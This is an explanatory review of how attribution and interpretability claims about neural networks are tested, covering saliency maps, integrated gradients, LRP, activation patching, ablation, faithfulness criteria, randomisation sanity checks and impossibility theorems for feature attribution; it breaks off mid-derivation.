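# How attribution claims about neural networks are tested: from plausible heatmaps to predicted intervention effects

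## Attribution claims and what it means to test one

A neural network's output alone does not show which parts of the input, or of the network, it depended on. Attribution methods score each input feature (such as a pixel or a word) or each internal component of the network to estimate how much it contributed to a particular output. Engineers use these scores to look for faults in a model, and an eye specialist might use them to decide how much to trust a network's grading of a retinal scan.

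Any attribution formula will give every pixel a number, but it is harder to say what that number means and how to find out if it is wrong.

### A photograph and a sentence

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) studies a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. For each class $c$, the network computes a score $S_c(I)$ from the image $I$. Suppose the network labels a photograph "dog" and we want to rank the pixels by their influence on the dog score. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixel values, the weights would give the ranking. Close to any one image, a weighted sum does approximate the score, although the score is not a weighted sum overall. The weights in this approximation are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. A saliency map displays the size of these derivatives as a heatmap.

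A bright pixel on the map represents the claim that a tiny change to it would move the dog score more than an equally tiny change to a dark pixel. A person looking at the map may well conclude something else, for instance that the network recognised the dog by its ears. Simonyan and colleagues also went somewhat beyond the claim when they expected the bright pixels to mark the object's location, which the derivative does not guarantee.

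*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". A language model assigns a number, called a logit, to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and here "Rome" gets the highest. An attribution method can score the words of the prompt or internal components, such as the output of an MLP layer (a block that processes each position in the text separately) or of an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions). A high score for one MLP output amounts to the claim that the logit for "Rome" would have been lower, relative to those of other tokens, if that output had been different.

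An attribution claim is incomplete until it specifies what would replace the pixel or component. The activations, meaning the numbers inside the network, carry many facts at once, including that the text is English, that it concerns a place, and that the place is the Colosseum. Replacing them with activations from "The Louvre is in" tests the effect of the landmark, while using activations from an Italian version of the prompt tests the effect of the language. Much of the trouble with attribution comes from claims that don't specify the replacement.

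### Scores from gradients

Let $f(x)$ be the output to explain, such as the dog score or the logit of "Rome", and let $x_i$ be one feature of the input $x$. The simplest attribution score is the gradient, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, which measures how fast the output changes as that feature changes slightly from its current value.

Multiplying the slope by the feature's value gives a score called gradient times input, $x_i \, \partial f/\partial x_i$. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) explains that this product estimates how much the output would change if the feature went to zero. The claim is therefore about removing the feature, which is closer to what most people want to know, but the estimate assumes that the slope stays constant as the feature goes to zero.

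Gradient times input can assign zero to an input that affects the output. One example is the one-variable network $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient times input is also zero, but setting $x$ to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

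Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used this example to motivate integrated gradients. Their method needs a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, collects the gradient at every point on the way, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

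$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the change in output. In general, the scores of all the features add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum approximates the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough.

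Integrated gradients divides up the difference between a network's output on the actual input and its output on a baseline, so the choice of baseline determines which difference is divided. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero. They use a black image for photographs. For text, they replace each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network, with a vector of zeros. No real word has that vector, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors.

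Because of the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, even if the network uses a cat's black color to identify it. Sundararajan and colleagues say that an image of random noise would also work as a baseline, but their reason for preferring black is that it may give cleaner pictures of edges, which concerns how the heatmap looks.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from a different idea. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the output value as a quantity of "relevance" and hand it back through the network one layer at a time, keeping the total constant, until it reaches the pixels. In the basic rule, each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each one fed into it:

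$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $k$. If neuron $k$ has a relevance of 2 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive relevances of 1.5 and 0.5.

LRP is a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy, and Bach and colleagues acknowledge that conserving total relevance does not by itself make the result meaningful. They construct a rule that conserves relevance but gives every input the same sign, as if no pixel ever counted against the answer. Shrikumar and colleagues then proved that, in networks built from piecewise-linear units, the basic rule yields exactly gradient times input when the sum includes the network's bias terms. Because two quite different derivations give the same scores, the derivation is a poor guide to what a score means, and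 the change the score predicts is a better one.

### Changing the network and measuring

All the scores so far come from a network left as it is, whereas activation patching changes activations during a run. In the Colosseum example, a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one activation with the saved value, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and checks how the model's output for "Rome" and "Paris" has changed.

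The patching effect is a plain difference, which Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, write for a component $n$ and average over many pairs of prompts:

$$c(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x \mid \mathrm{do}(n \leftarrow n(x')))\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $x$ is the original prompt and $x'$ is the second prompt. The "do" marks a value the experimenter sets by hand, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a measure of the output, commonly the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". If that difference is 4 in the normal run and 1 in the patched run, the effect is −3. The second prompt plays the same role as the baseline in integrated gradients.

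Even a direct measurement like this can be misread. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of patching. Copying an activation from the prompt with the right answer into the other run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the opposite direction tests whether it is necessary. Suppose two attention heads each carry the landmark's identity and either one is enough. Replacing the activation of one head changes nothing, so a researcher who patched only in that direction, one head at a time, would conclude that neither head matters.

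In an ablation, researchers try to remove a component's entire contribution to a network. Later layers still need an input, so the researchers replace the component's output with zero, its average over a set of inputs (mean ablation), or its value on another input drawn at random (resample ablation). *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage from this replacement. It deletes information that later layers needed, which is the effect researchers want to measure. It can also insert false information, which the paper calls spoofing, so that later layers process a different input or a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

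To measure spoofing, they searched for the constant that does the least damage when it replaces a component. Any constant deletes all the information the component had about the input, so any extra damage from another constant must come from spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% of the damage that zero did, so nearly nine tenths of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation came from spoofing. The corresponding medians were 33.0% for mean ablation and 17.7% for resampling.

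Mean and resample ablation stay closer to the network's normal activations, but they test a narrower claim. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that these methods delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. If every input is an English sentence, a component that only detects English will seem to do nothing. This helps researchers who are studying one specific task, as long as they account for it when they state the result.

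The results also depend on how the prompt is corrupted. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares adding random noise to the subject of a sentence with swapping in a similar subject. Zhang and Nanda used both methods to find where GPT-2 XL, a larger model of the same family, handles facts. Noise produced a peak in the middle layers two to five times as high as the swap did, and in a separate task the two methods picked out different attention heads. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise partly breaks the model's ordinary mechanisms, and they recommend the swap.

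### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the field the two terms it usually uses to judge explanations. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge relies on it to understand a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

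Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap between plausible and faithful explanations with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words have nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. A heatmap ranks words by relevance, so a researcher can test it by erasing the top-ranked words and seeing whether the output changes.

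*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also requires that the check be able to refute the explanation. Many evaluations fail this requirement, such as showing a heatmap to colleagues who will find some sense in almost any heatmap.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that strict faithfulness is unattainable because every explanation simplifies. They called for a graded notion but did not supply one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, August 2026) offers a graded definition, relative to a stated family of interventions and a stated tolerance $\xi$. The definition has two conditions.

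To agree with the interventions, the scores must predict their effects to within a tolerance $\xi$: $|\Delta\ell - \hat{\Delta}\ell| \le \xi$, where $\hat{\Delta}\ell$ is the change in a logit that the scores imply and $\Delta\ell$ is the change a researcher observes after intervening. Suppose a method predicts that hiding the word "Colosseum" will lower the logit of "Rome" by 3, and the logit falls by 2.8. The error is 0.2, so with a tolerance of 0.5 the method passes for this word.

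A test is valid only if the model's training prepared it for the interventions, either because such altered states occurred in training or because training explicitly regularised the model for them. Madsen and colleagues built their own model, Steerling-8B, around this condition. It learns by filling in hidden words, so an input with a hidden word is normal for it. A standard model that learns only to predict the next word is not trained on such inputs, so its output after a word is blanked out may reflect only its response to strange input. The same condition applies to interventions inside a network. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that zero ablation usually creates abnormal states, except in networks whose training involved randomly dropping layers.

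Madsen and colleagues use the two conditions to sort the older methods. Gradients tend to fail agreement because they measure the effect of a small change to the input, while the user wants to know the effect of removing part of it. The gradient predicts that effect well where the network is close to linear over the whole change, but a user who has only received a finished model may have no way of knowing whether it is. Methods that blank out parts of the input tend to fail validity.

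Taken literally, validity would rule out most work on ordinary language models, because they aren't trained on patched activations, and it would favour researchers who build models to meet the condition. The concern behind it is still real. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide range of common interventions push activations away from their natural values, and it gives artificial examples in which an intervention produces the expected behaviour through a pathway that is normally inactive. A follow-up, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), stresses that some of this divergence is harmless because it lies in directions that later layers ignore, but that real networks come with no known correct answers for telling harmless divergence from misleading divergence. For ordinary models, it seems reasonable to require only that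 researchers give grounds for thinking the altered state still engages the network's usual mechanism. Researchers vary greatly in how well they have done this.

### The return of attribution

From 2013 to about 2017, researchers developed many gradient-based methods and presented them largely through heatmaps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues found that some popular methods produced much the same heatmaps after they had randomised the network's weights. Researchers later returned to gradients to study circuits, the subsets of a language model's components that carry out a given behaviour. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the results of activation patching for all components at once, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues added LRP's rules to this procedure. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) ranks components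 using integrated gradients, with a contrasting sentence as the baseline, and tests the resulting circuits on sentence pairs not used in the selection. *DifFRACT* (2026) builds attribution graphs, which chart how internal features influence one another, for an image generator and compares the predicted influences with the measured effects of ablation. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) describes its attribution scores as correlational and tests them separately by switching features off or turning them up or down inside the language model.

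The formulas in this later work are recognisably those of 2013 to 2017, which raises the question of what, if anything, justified their return. Better tests are the obvious candidate. Other possibilities include that the formulas improved, that internal components are easier to score than pixels, or that researchers now make smaller claims.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, provide a basis for defining when a claim about a network is "justified". They sort claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which rises from associations to the effects of interventions and then to counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. For example, if the activations in one layer of a model predict whether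 it will refuse a harmful request, that shows a person can read refusal from the layer. If altering those activations makes the model refuse, that shows the alteration has this effect under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that the layer is *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will survive a new kind of attack.

Here, a use of attribution is legitimate when the evidence supports the particular claim being made, so no method is legitimate in general. The 2013 saliency map was legitimate as a record of which pixels the dog score is locally most sensitive to, because the derivative measures exactly that, but using the map to explain how the network recognises dogs required evidence that nobody had yet collected. Using a gradient score only to choose which fifty components to patch first involves a much weaker claim than explaining a mechanism. Patching will show whether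 those fifty were worth testing, but not which important components the score missed.

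## Heatmaps judged by eye and methods justified by axioms

In some of the original papers on early attribution methods, the inventors judged their method only by how the heatmaps looked, but in others they did not. Critics often make this complaint about the early methods in general. For example, Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, lists five of them, including Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, and writes that nobody evaluated any of them quantitatively.

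### What the original papers offered

*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation. The method carries the gradient backwards through the network, but at each ReLU it sets the signal to zero if the unit was inactive or the signal is negative. Zeroing the negative signals blocks neurons that lower the output, so the result is no longer a true gradient.

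Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work at the last convolutional layer of an image network. Each feature map $A^k$ in that layer is a coarse grid that records where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score for class $c$ over each feature map to get a weight $\alpha_k^c$, and then adds up the maps:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

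The ReLU keeps only the regions that support the class. The resulting heatmap is blurry, so Selvaraju and colleagues multiply it by a guided backpropagation map to restore fine detail and call the product Guided Grad-CAM.

*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to many copies of an image, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages the maps. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), about four months before their better-known paper with the axioms.

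All of these papers print example heatmaps. They differ in what else they offer:

| Paper | Locating objects | Human studies | Changing the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simonyan and colleagues, 2013 | competition entry | none | none |
| Springenberg and colleagues, 2014 | none | none | none |
| Selvaraju and colleagues, 2016 | two tests | 43 and 54 workers | 2,510 images |
| Sundararajan and colleagues, 2016 | 100 images | none | 150 images |
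| Sundararajan and colleagues, 2017 | none | none | none |
| Smilkov and colleagues, 2017 | none | none | none |

The complaint fits guided backpropagation best. Springenberg and colleagues wrote mainly about classifier design, and they report their classifiers' error rates to a hundredth of a percentage point. Their evidence for guided backpropagation is a set of pictures that look sharper and cleaner than those from two older methods.

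Smilkov and colleagues say they judged by eye because there is "no ground truth to allow for quantitative evaluation". They inspected 200 random images to see whether the highlights fell on the object and not on the background, and pictures with two objects to see whether the map for each class picked out the right one. They also chose the amount of noise by eye. Apart from how the maps looked, they justified smoothing on the grounds that the gradient at a pixel can swing sharply when the image changes too little for a person to notice, so an average should mean more than any single value. They admitted, however, that the scattered bright pixels in a raw gradient map might be a true picture of how the network decides, in which case smoothing hides it.

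Simonyan and colleagues used their saliency maps to draw boxes around objects for an object-localization competition. They treated the brightest 5% of pixels in each map as a sample of the object and the dimmest 30% as a sample of the background, and a colour-segmentation program then estimated the object's full extent. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, but the winner had trained on object locations, while their network had learned only from class labels. Their entry from the year before, which also trained on locations, had an error rate of 50.0%. Some of the method's accuracy comes from the segmentation program, which can fill in a whole dog from a few bright pixels on its head.

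Selvaraju and colleagues first compared methods by the boxes they produced for the classifier VGG-16. When only the network's top prediction counted, the boxes were wrong for 56.5% of images with Grad-CAM and 61.1% with gradient maps. Both figures include the 30.4% of images that the network misclassified. A second test, on GoogLeNet, counted a map as correct if its brightest spot fell on the named object, or if it was faint throughout when the object was absent. Grad-CAM scored 70.6% and a rival method 60.3%. In their 2016 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues found that on 82 of 100 images, integrated gradients put more of the attribution inside a human-drawn box than the plain gradient did.

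Only Selvaraju and colleagues ran human studies. In the first, 43 online workers saw a map for one of two objects in a photograph and had to say which object it depicted. They were right for 61.2% of the Guided Grad-CAM maps and 44.4% of the guided backpropagation maps, while guessing would be right about half the time. In the second, 54 workers compared maps from two networks that had given the same correct answer, and rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to +2. The ratings favoured the more accurate network by 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with guided backpropagation. The maps therefore carried some information about the networks, although the workers may just have preferred tidier pictures.

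Two of the papers also report experiments that changed the image and measured the effect on the class score. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of each image and ranked the patches by how much the score changed. The rank correlation with the heatmap, where 1 would be perfect agreement, was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. This tested interventional faithfulness two years before researchers in the field began to demand such tests. Grad-CAM's agreement with the measured effects was weak, though better than that of rival methods. In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out the top-ranked tenth of the pixels and found that the class score fell further when the pixels were ranked by integrated gradients than by the plain gradient. But they thought no available test was perfect and fell back on what they called "eyeballing". Their 2017 paper reports neither of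 the earlier results and relies on worked examples from five networks.

### Why a sensible-looking map is weak evidence

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, describe a set of photographs in which polar bears are the only animals shown with snow. A classifier could label every bear correctly by detecting the snow. An accurate heatmap for that classifier would highlight the snow, which would look like a failure of the method. A person judging by eye already knows where the bear is, and so tends to favor a heatmap that outlines it, even though that heatmap would be wrong.

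Heatmaps can also easily outline objects by accident. Smilkov and colleagues warn that multiplying a gradient map by the image can copy the image's edges into the result, even when the gradient map has none. Adebayo and colleagues later pointed out that an edge detector, which involves no trained network, produces similar pictures. When Dabkowski and Gal trained a second network to draw saliency maps for a classifier, it at first marked the most prominent object whatever class they asked about. They corrected this by sometimes asking about a class that was not in the picture and penalising any mark the network then made.

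A localisation score quantifies the same judgement, so it has the same weakness. Sundararajan and colleagues make this point about a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, for which integrated gradients also highlights the leaf under the insect. The leaf may well have contributed to the label, but a test that counts only attribution inside the butterfly's box would give the map a lower score. Photographers also tend to put their subject in the middle, and Dabkowski and Gal report that a fixed box in the centre of every image has a localisation error of 46.3%, compared with 41.7% for gradient maps. The fixed box uses neither the photograph nor the network, so most of the gradient maps' success on this test can be explained without reference to what the network computed.

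Selvaraju and colleagues also altered a photograph of a dog and a cat, too slightly for a person to see, until the network was more than 99.99% confident that it showed an airliner. The network's probability for "tiger cat" fell below one in a quadrillion. Grad-CAM's maps for the cat and the dog still highlighted both animals, which they count as robustness. The maps may be correct, because the cat's pixels may still raise the cat score, but someone who saw only those maps couldn't tell that the network's answer was now "airliner".

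### The axioms behind integrated gradients

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues reported that every empirical test they could think of mixed up errors of the attribution method, oddities of the model and side effects of altering the data. For example, if the class score drops after someone deletes the top-ranked pixels, the ranking may be good, or the network may be reacting to an image unlike any it saw in training. A heatmap that highlights a leaf may reflect a fault in the method or the network's real dependence on the leaf. An axiom avoids this confusion because it is a property that one can prove about the method's formula.

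Their first axiom, sensitivity, requires a feature to get a non-zero score if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and the network's outputs differ. The plain gradient fails this requirement wherever the output has levelled off, which is common in real networks. In 2016 Sundararajan and colleagues scaled thirty random photographs from black to full brightness, and for most of them the class score had already flattened at a fifth of full brightness. A companion axiom requires a score of zero for any feature that does not affect the output.

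Implementation invariance requires that two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores, even if their internal structures differ. LRP violates this axiom because its rules propagate relevance backward through each network's particular layers. The axiom makes sense for questions about how outputs depend on inputs, but it is poorly suited to questions about mechanism, since two networks can compute the same function in different ways and the axiom forbids scores that reflect the difference. That may be why researchers still reused LRP's rules to study circuits, where the internal structure is the subject.

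Sundararajan and colleagues combined these axioms with completeness, the rule about the scores' total, and with linearity, which requires the scores for a weighted sum of two networks to equal the same weighted sum of their separate scores. They borrowed a theorem from economics about sharing the cost of a joint project, which implies that only methods that collect gradients along some path from the baseline to the input meet all the conditions. Among methods that use a single path, only the one that follows a straight line always gives equal scores to two features that play the same role and have the same values.

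The uniqueness disappears if one allows averages over several paths. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$. Integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the straight line from baseline to input. A method from game theory, which switches the features on one at a time and averages over the possible orders, gives each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective. The axioms are still used despite this. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) presents integrated gradients through much the same list of properties and calls it the most widely used path method. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce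 similar scores, so agreement between two such methods only weakly confirms either.

None of the axioms fixes the baseline. Suppose, as a toy version of the butterfly photograph, that a network's output is the product $f = b \times l$, where $b$ is 1 if the butterfly is visible and $l$ is 1 if the leaf is. In the actual photograph both are 1, so the output is 1. Integrated gradients gives these scores for two different baselines:

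| Baseline | Output on the baseline | Score of the butterfly | Score of the leaf | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Leaf without the butterfly | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both rows satisfy completeness. The first divides up the difference in the model's output between the photograph and a black image, and the second divides up the difference between the photograph and a picture of the leaf without the butterfly. Sundararajan and colleagues' preference for the black image is practical advice that does not follow from the axioms.

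The example also shows that a complete set of scores can fail to predict simple interventions. Blacking out the butterfly alone lowers the output from 1 to 0, and so does blacking out the leaf alone. Scores of one half predict neither effect. No complete method could predict both, because the effects add up to 2 and the scores must add up to 1.

### An impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked what a user can infer about a model from scores that satisfy such axioms. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is linear in their sense if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients meets both conditions, as does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations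 of the other features.

The theorem concerns how the output responds to a small change in one feature from its current value. For example, a loan applicant might want to know whether raising some figure on the form would help. Suppose two models use that figure as their only feature, with a baseline of 0 and the applicant at 1. The first model is $f(x) = x$. The second rises to 2 at $x = ½$ and then falls, passing through 1 at $x = 1$. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant, so any attribution method that satisfies completeness must give the feature a score of 1 in both. Yet raising the figure slightly would help the applicant under the first model and hurt under the second.

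Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any attribution score and any behaviour near the input, some model has both, because one can bend the function between the input's neighbourhood and the baseline to produce the required score. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features. The proof requires a baseline outside the neighbourhood and a class of models rich enough to contain such functions, such as ReLU networks of moderate size.

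"No better than random guessing" has a narrow meaning here. Suppose the user must decide from the score alone whether the output rises or falls with the feature. Specificity is the probability of a correct answer for the worst-case model that rises, and sensitivity is the same probability for the worst-case model that falls. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

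A coin flip achieves one half on each, and always answering "falls" achieves 0 and 1. No way of reading the scores has a better worst-case guarantee than ignoring them. Typical trained networks may be far from the worst case, so this does not imply that half of the answers about them will be wrong.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore studied average cases too. For the simple models $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a bell curve, they proved that under mild conditions the sign of the score differs from the sign of the slope between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and moved features up and down by as much as a tenth of their range. They tested whether the scores could be used to predict which direction would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed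 close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on the three image datasets. The image result is weaker evidence against heatmaps than it seems, because each feature was a single pixel and people read heatmaps by region.

All of these methods still recover a linear model's behaviour exactly. For small enough changes to the input, the plain gradient is always right, but complete and linear methods can still fail because they depend on a distant baseline. A user can also skip attribution and run the model repeatedly on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if the output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 runs are enough to tell whether a model responds to any of ten pixels in a watermark, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%.

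The theorem also does not cover moving a feature all the way to its baseline value, which is the kind of change that ablation and activation patching make. It applies only to conclusions that rest on the score alone, so it is not an argument against using scores to choose which changes to try. Bilodeau and colleagues cite one such conclusion, from a study of cancer trials that took scores near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the measured benefit to patients.

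*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a separate limit for strongly correlated features. Equally accurate models can rely on different features from a correlated group, so no full ranking of the features can be both faithful to each model and stable across models.

### What looking is good for

An explanation is useful only if people can understand it. Selvaraju and colleagues note that a completely faithful explanation might be a description of the entire network, which nobody could take in. Chaszczewicz adds that people may actually use heatmaps by looking at them, in which case a good score on some metric would not be enough, and someone would have to check that the conclusions people reach by eye are useful for their task. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found that the maps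 sometimes helped but often made no difference or made people perform worse. The benefits usually appeared only where the AI's prediction was wrong if the task was to judge the AI, and only where it was right if the task was to judge the image.

Looking at heatmaps has also exposed faults in networks. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search. It did well on other pictures from the same search but reached only 82% on a more balanced test. Grad-CAM's maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was relying on gender. Its errors and training data supported this. The network was labelling female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors, and in the training pictures 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training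 set, keeping its size the same, accuracy rose to 90%.

Sundararajan and colleagues found a fault in a chemistry network in a similar way. Integrated gradients gave identical scores to several atoms in a molecule even though the atoms were bonded to different neighbours. They then examined the network's design and found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so atoms of the same type with the same numbers of bonds always contributed equally.

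In both cases the heatmap raised a suspicion that other evidence confirmed. A surprising heatmap can also be misleading. In their 2016 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues show a photograph of a camera for which the plain gradient mostly highlighted the area to the left of the camera and above it. When they blacked out parts of that area and ran the network again, its score for "reflex camera" rose from 0.994 to 0.997.

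## Randomisation tests and planted answers

If a heatmap explains what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses that learning. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues based two tests on this idea that don't require knowing the correct heatmap.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

For the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, from the output layer back towards the input, until no trained weights were left. At each step, they drew a new heatmap of the same image. In a variant, they randomised a single layer and left the others unchanged, to find out which layers each method depends on.

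For the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a new network until it matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Because these labels have nothing to do with the images, the network can only memorise them, and it does no better than chance on new images. They then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a method produced the same heatmaps for a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses as for one trained on the correct diagnoses, those heatmaps could not explain how a scan relates to the right diagnosis.

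The largest network in the weight test was Inception v3, which classifies ImageNet photographs and was randomised in 17 steps. The test also used two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and on small pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST). The label test used only the small networks.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared heatmaps from before and after randomisation in four ways. The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches. Another measure compares the directions of the edges in each part of the two maps. The other two are rank correlations between the pixels' scores, one with the signs and one without. Removing the signs can hide a large change. If three pixels score 5, −4 and 1 before randomisation and −5, 4 and 1 afterwards, the unsigned ranking is unchanged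 but the signed ranking is exactly reversed. A heatmap that shows only the size of the scores would look the same both times.

### Which methods passed

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the weight test on every network and dataset, because their maps hardly changed however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. In the label test the guided backpropagation maps did change, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, which a person could easily take for a sensible explanation. For a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps from the trained network and a completely random one.

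Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. On Inception v3, the outline of a bird remained visible after several steps of randomisation, and the unsigned correlation, the SSIM and the edge measure all reflected this resemblance. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline survives because both methods multiply a gradient by the input, or by its difference from a baseline. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random numbers instead of a gradient, the image still dominated the result, especially for digits on an empty background. A user who looks only at where the map is bright would miss the change, which appears in whether each pixel counts for or against the answer.

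This paper did not reject the plain gradient, the oldest and simplest of these methods, though people sometimes remember it as rejecting gradients in general. Guided backpropagation, which alters the gradient, failed, and Guided Grad-CAM takes its fine detail from guided backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues' human studies suggested that Guided Grad-CAM still carries some information about the network, which presumably comes from its other component, the coarse Grad-CAM map.

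### Why guided backpropagation redraws the photograph

Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and its variants produced the maps that looked most like an edge detector's output and changed least under randomisation.

Edges can appear in a heatmap even when the network is untrained. For example, a network might slide one random 3×3 filter across an image, apply a ReLU at each position and add up the results. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it are active. In a patch of clear sky, all the positions are in the same state, so neighbouring pixels get the same gradient. At the edge of a roof, the states differ, so the gradient changes and the edge appears on the map.

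Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved a stronger result for guided backpropagation. They consider a convolutional network with random weights and one hidden layer. Let $y$ be a small patch of the image. A filter $w_i$ is active on the patch if $w_i \cdot y > 0$, which means that it points at least roughly in the same direction as the patch, and a weight $v_i$ connects it to the class score. Guided backpropagation drops every filter whose $v_i$ is negative. With many filters, the average that it sends back to the patch is

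$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{ReLU}(v_i)\,\mathbb{1}[w_i\cdot y>0]\;w_i \;\approx\; \frac{c^2}{2\pi}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

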